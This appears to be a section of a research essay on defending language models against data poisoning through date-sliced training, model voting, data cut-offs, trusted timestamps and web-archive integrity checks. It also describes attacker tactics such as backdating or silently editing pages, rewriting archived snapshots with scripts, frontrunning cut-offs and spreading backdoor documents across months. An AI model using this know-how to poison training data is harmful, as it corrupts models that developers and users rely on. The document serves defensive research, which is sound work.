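### What dividing the data costs in accuracy

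For language models, the best measurement of this cost comes from work with a different purpose. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, wanted a model that would not use knowledge from after the date of a question. They divided 100 billion tokens of web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year slices and trained a 480-million-parameter model on each. They also trained a single model on all the text, then compared average scores on eight standard tests:

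| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all the text | 52.5% |
| The six separate models, on average | 47.8% |
| The six models combined with equal weights | 49.3% |
| The six models combined with learned weights | 49.6% |

Combining the models recovered about a third of the performance lost by dividing the data, leaving a loss of around three percentage points. However, two-year slices are very coarse for a security measure. Monthly slices of the same text would contain about 0.7 billion tokens each, compared with 9 to 25 billion in the experiment, so the loss would presumably be much larger.

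A model trained on a short slice of the data can also miss patterns that span several slices. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) compared nine versions of the language model T5, each trained on one year of text, with a single model given the year of each text. In its example, a model trained on only one year may not learn that the NBA championships take place every year and the football World Cup every four.

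Faro and colleagues combined the models by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible next word. This does not provide the voting guarantee, because a very confident model counts for more than a less confident one. Suppose five clean models each give the right word a probability of 15% and spread the rest over many others. If a poisoned sixth model gives a different word 100%, that word's average is at least 16.7%, while the right word's is 12.5%. In a simple vote, the right word would have won by 5 to 1. Learned weights add another risk, because poisoned text could influence them.

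### Leaving out the newest data

A much simpler option for a developer worried only about late attacks is to discard all data from the last τ periods and train one model on the rest. An attack of earliness τ or less then contributes nothing to the training data, so the model is exactly what it would have been without the attack. This guarantee covers every answer the model gives, while voting protects only the answers on which the older models agree clearly enough.

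The drawback is that the model has no information about the last τ periods. Voting mostly shares this drawback, even though the newest models take part. An answer is guaranteed to withstand an attack of earliness τ only if it leads by more than τ votes among the older models, which would then have produced the same answer without the newest ones. The newest models can therefore change only the answers that have no guarantee. In the example with nine monthly models, if a government had changed last month, the two newest models could not outvote the seven older ones.

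Voting still has two advantages over a cut-off. It can outvote a short attack from long ago, whereas a cut-off keeps all the old data, including any poison. The developer can also tell from the vote counts how long an attack each answer would withstand, and so need not choose a single value of τ before training.

A cut-off requires care with pages that change. Suppose a developer decides in December to exclude everything from after June, and filters articles by publication date. An article from 2019 passes this test even if an attacker rewrote it in November. The Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes an innocent case in which the New York Times reworded a passage without changing the article's date or noting the edit. The earlier wording survived in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. To apply the cut-off to the text itself, the developer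 has to use a copy saved before June.

The same goes for images at addresses that a dataset has listed for years. If the developer has neither an old copy of an image nor a hash of one, the only safe choice under a strict cut-off is to leave the image out.

Even when a developer uses old copies, an attacker can frontrun a predictable cut-off date, for example by editing a Wikipedia article just before it. The guarantee does not cover such edits because they fall outside the protected period, but the developer can remove them by applying trusted moderators' later reversions, as in a holding period.

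### From labels to generated text

Voting works when there are few possible answers. Two language models can answer a question equally well without sharing a sentence, so if only identical answers were counted together, nearly every answer would get one vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100 possible 100-token answers.

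Voting on one token at a time keeps the number of options manageable, but each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the tenth token means little if an attacker can change the second. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have all the models vote on a token and add the winner to the text before voting on the next. The guarantee for a passage is the weakest of its tokens' guarantees. They also tried having the models vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but the votes are split among more options as the phrases get longer.

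A stability guarantee means that an attacker cannot change the model's output at all, while a validity guarantee means that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. A harmless change of wording violates stability but not validity, so validity is usually more useful and holds for longer passages.

In one experiment, researchers divided a set of human preference data into 20 parts and used each to fine-tune a copy of OLMo-1B, a small language model. Ordinary voting among the copies guaranteed that one poisoned example could not change the first 6.1 tokens on average, and a more elaborate voting scheme raised this to 8.1. With nine poisoned examples, both figures fell below one token. Resistance to a harmful response chosen by the attacker lasted about 21 tokens with one poisoned example and about 9 tokens with nine poisoned examples.

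These guarantees are based on the number of poisoned examples, not their dates, but they could be adapted. The calculation assumes that, in the worst case, one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model, so the guarantees really depend on how many models are corrupted. If each of the 20 parts came from a different month, the same calculation would cover an attack confined to one month, however many examples it poisoned. The guaranteed passages might be even shorter, since models trained on different months would probably agree less often than models trained on random parts of the same data. Neither Ghitu and Wicker nor Faro and colleagues tested this combination.

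Actual attacks were much less successful than the guarantees allow. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack, its highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%. Against the 20 models voting together, it succeeded 5.7% of the time. Voting may therefore be useful even where its guarantee covers only a few words.

This approach suits short, structured outputs better. In another experiment, 500 small models voted on which software tool an agent should use. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to force a different valid choice. But answering a request took 150 seconds when one graphics processor ran all the models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

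*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) called keeping a collection of large language models "undesirable in practice". *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) makes a similar objection to voting defences in general, which may require thousands of models and far more data than a single model needs. Dividing data by date reduces the number of models needed, because a short attack can reach only a few periods. Even so, most developers of large systems could not pretrain 25 separate models.

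Ghitu and Wicker avoided most of this computation by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model. This protects only the fine-tuning stage. If someone poisoned the web text used for pretraining, all the copies would start with the same fault and could all vote for the attacker's answer.

Developers who keep training one model on new text could get part of the benefit with less computation by using their saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from successive dates. A checkpoint from June cannot contain poison from July, so an attack of earliness τ can affect only the checkpoints from the last τ periods. The developer could take a vote across the checkpoints' outputs, or compare the newest checkpoint with an older one and investigate facts on which they disagree. This method would give no protection based on duration, because every later checkpoint builds on the poisoned ones.

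Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, show why such a comparison could be worthwhile. They continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a mix of true and false short texts about 52 well-established facts. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The models' answers often changed suddenly after long stable stretches. The experiment used only texts about the chosen facts, so the percentages do not apply to a normal update, where nearly all the text would be about other subjects. But an attacker might well supply most of the recent text on an obscure subject.

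### Which dates a developer can rely on

All these methods need the date each piece of text was written, which the web does not reliably record. A page's owner controls the date shown on it. The date on which a crawler saved the page is much harder to forge, but it is often much later than the date the text was written. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a Common Crawl release from 2023 contained many old versions of Wikipedia articles, dating back as far as 2016. In RedPajama, an open training dataset that also includes a direct Wikipedia dump, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

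A crawler can save an attacker's text only after the attacker has posted it, so the recorded date may be later than the posting date but never earlier. If the developer discards everything saved in the last six months, this removes anything planted in those months, along with a lot of older text that the crawler found late.

Guarantees based on an attack's duration are more fragile. An attacker might post 1,000 comments in one week, and the crawler might find them over the next ten months. The attack would then appear to last ten months in the recorded dates, and it could reach every model in the vote. A comment that stays online can also appear in repeated crawls. The developer can remove these repeats by keeping a passage only in the slice where it first appears, but cannot tell how long it had been online before that.

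| Date that the developer uses | Guarantee against late attacks | Guarantee against short attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Date shown on the page | Fails if the owner backdates text or changes it silently | Fails for the same reasons |
| Date of each crawl | Holds, but discards some old text | Fails when the crawler finds the poison gradually or repeatedly |
| First crawl that contains the passage | Holds, but discards some old text | Fails only when the crawler finds the poison gradually |

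Trusted timestamps can provide stronger evidence of when a document existed. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes a service that takes a document's hash, combines it in a Merkle tree with the other hashes that arrive in the same second, and returns a proof of inclusion. Anyone who trusts the service can later confirm that the document existed by that time.

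For training data, the timestamp would have to come from a crawler or archive that fetched the page from the public web, because a stamp that the author requested proves only that the document existed at that time. An attacker could write poisoned pages today, have them stamped, keep them private for three years and then publish them. The stamps would be genuine but three years too early, since the birth date is supposed to record when a page became available for collection.

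### Old copies that change

Web archives are the natural place to find a page as it was before a cut-off, but a saved copy can later display different content. *Rewriting History* (2017), from the University of Washington's Security Lab, describes how researchers there made a 2011 snapshot display content from 2017. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues tested eight archives in *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (2025) and found that in seven, a website's owner could change how a snapshot looked after the archive saved it. The owner hides a small program in the page before the archive copies it. Whenever someone opens the snapshot, the program runs and fetches new text, either from the live web or from a later snapshot in the same archive.

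This attack changes what a browser displays but not the originally saved file. A developer who extracts text from that file without running its scripts, as is usual with Common Crawl data, would not receive the new text. The danger is greater for someone who fills gaps in a dataset by opening archived pages in an automated browser.

Archive.today was the only one of the eight that resisted this attack, because it removes all programs from the pages it saves. In February 2026, however, Wikipedia editors found evidence that its operator had altered some saved pages, replacing an alias the operator used with the name of a blogger the operator was in dispute with. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia decided two days later to stop using the site, to which it had almost 700,000 links. The known alterations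 were few and had nothing to do with AI, but they show that relying on a snapshot's old date means trusting the people who run the archive.

Outsiders cannot easily detect such changes with ordinary hashes. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 14 months. The hash changed at least once for 88% of the pages. Archives can change the hash by adding banners, rewriting links or combining a page with images saved at other times. Most archives do not let the public download the original files, which would be easier to check. Common Crawl does, so a developer could hash Common Crawl's files on release and compare them years later.

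*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes storing the hashes of archived pages in several independent archives, since someone who can alter a page in one archive can probably also alter a hash stored beside it. Operators of different archives would then have to cooperate to change a page unnoticed.

### Attackers who wait

Even when dates are accurate, an attacker can evade a cut-off by planting text earlier. A six-month cut-off does not exclude text planted seven months before data collection ends, provided the text stays online until somebody copies it. Forcing the attacker to start earlier helps only if moderators use the extra time to find the text.

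Voting increases the number of documents that a patient attacker has to plant. Suppose that a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents in each model's training data, the number that Souly and colleagues found for a very simple backdoor. If each model trains on one month of data (n = 1), an attacker has to plant 1,250 documents across five months to control five out of nine monthly models. If each model trains on three months of data, each batch of 250 documents reaches three models. Two batches planted two months apart then reach five models, so 500 documents are enough. The overlap makes the models more accurate, but it also reduces the number of documents the attacker needs.

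An attacker might also watch how each updated model behaves and adjust the next batch. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies this case and calls Wang and Feizi's setting the closest to its own, but criticises it for assuming that the attacker prepares all the poison at once. This criticism barely affects the vote count, which already assumes that the attacker completely controls every affected model. But learning from several updates takes time, which lengthens the attack's duration and so lets the attacker reach more of the models.

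Temporal aggregation gives no guarantee against someone who publishes poisoned text steadily for years, as a propaganda network can. Every period then contains some poisoned text, so every model that votes has some in its training data.
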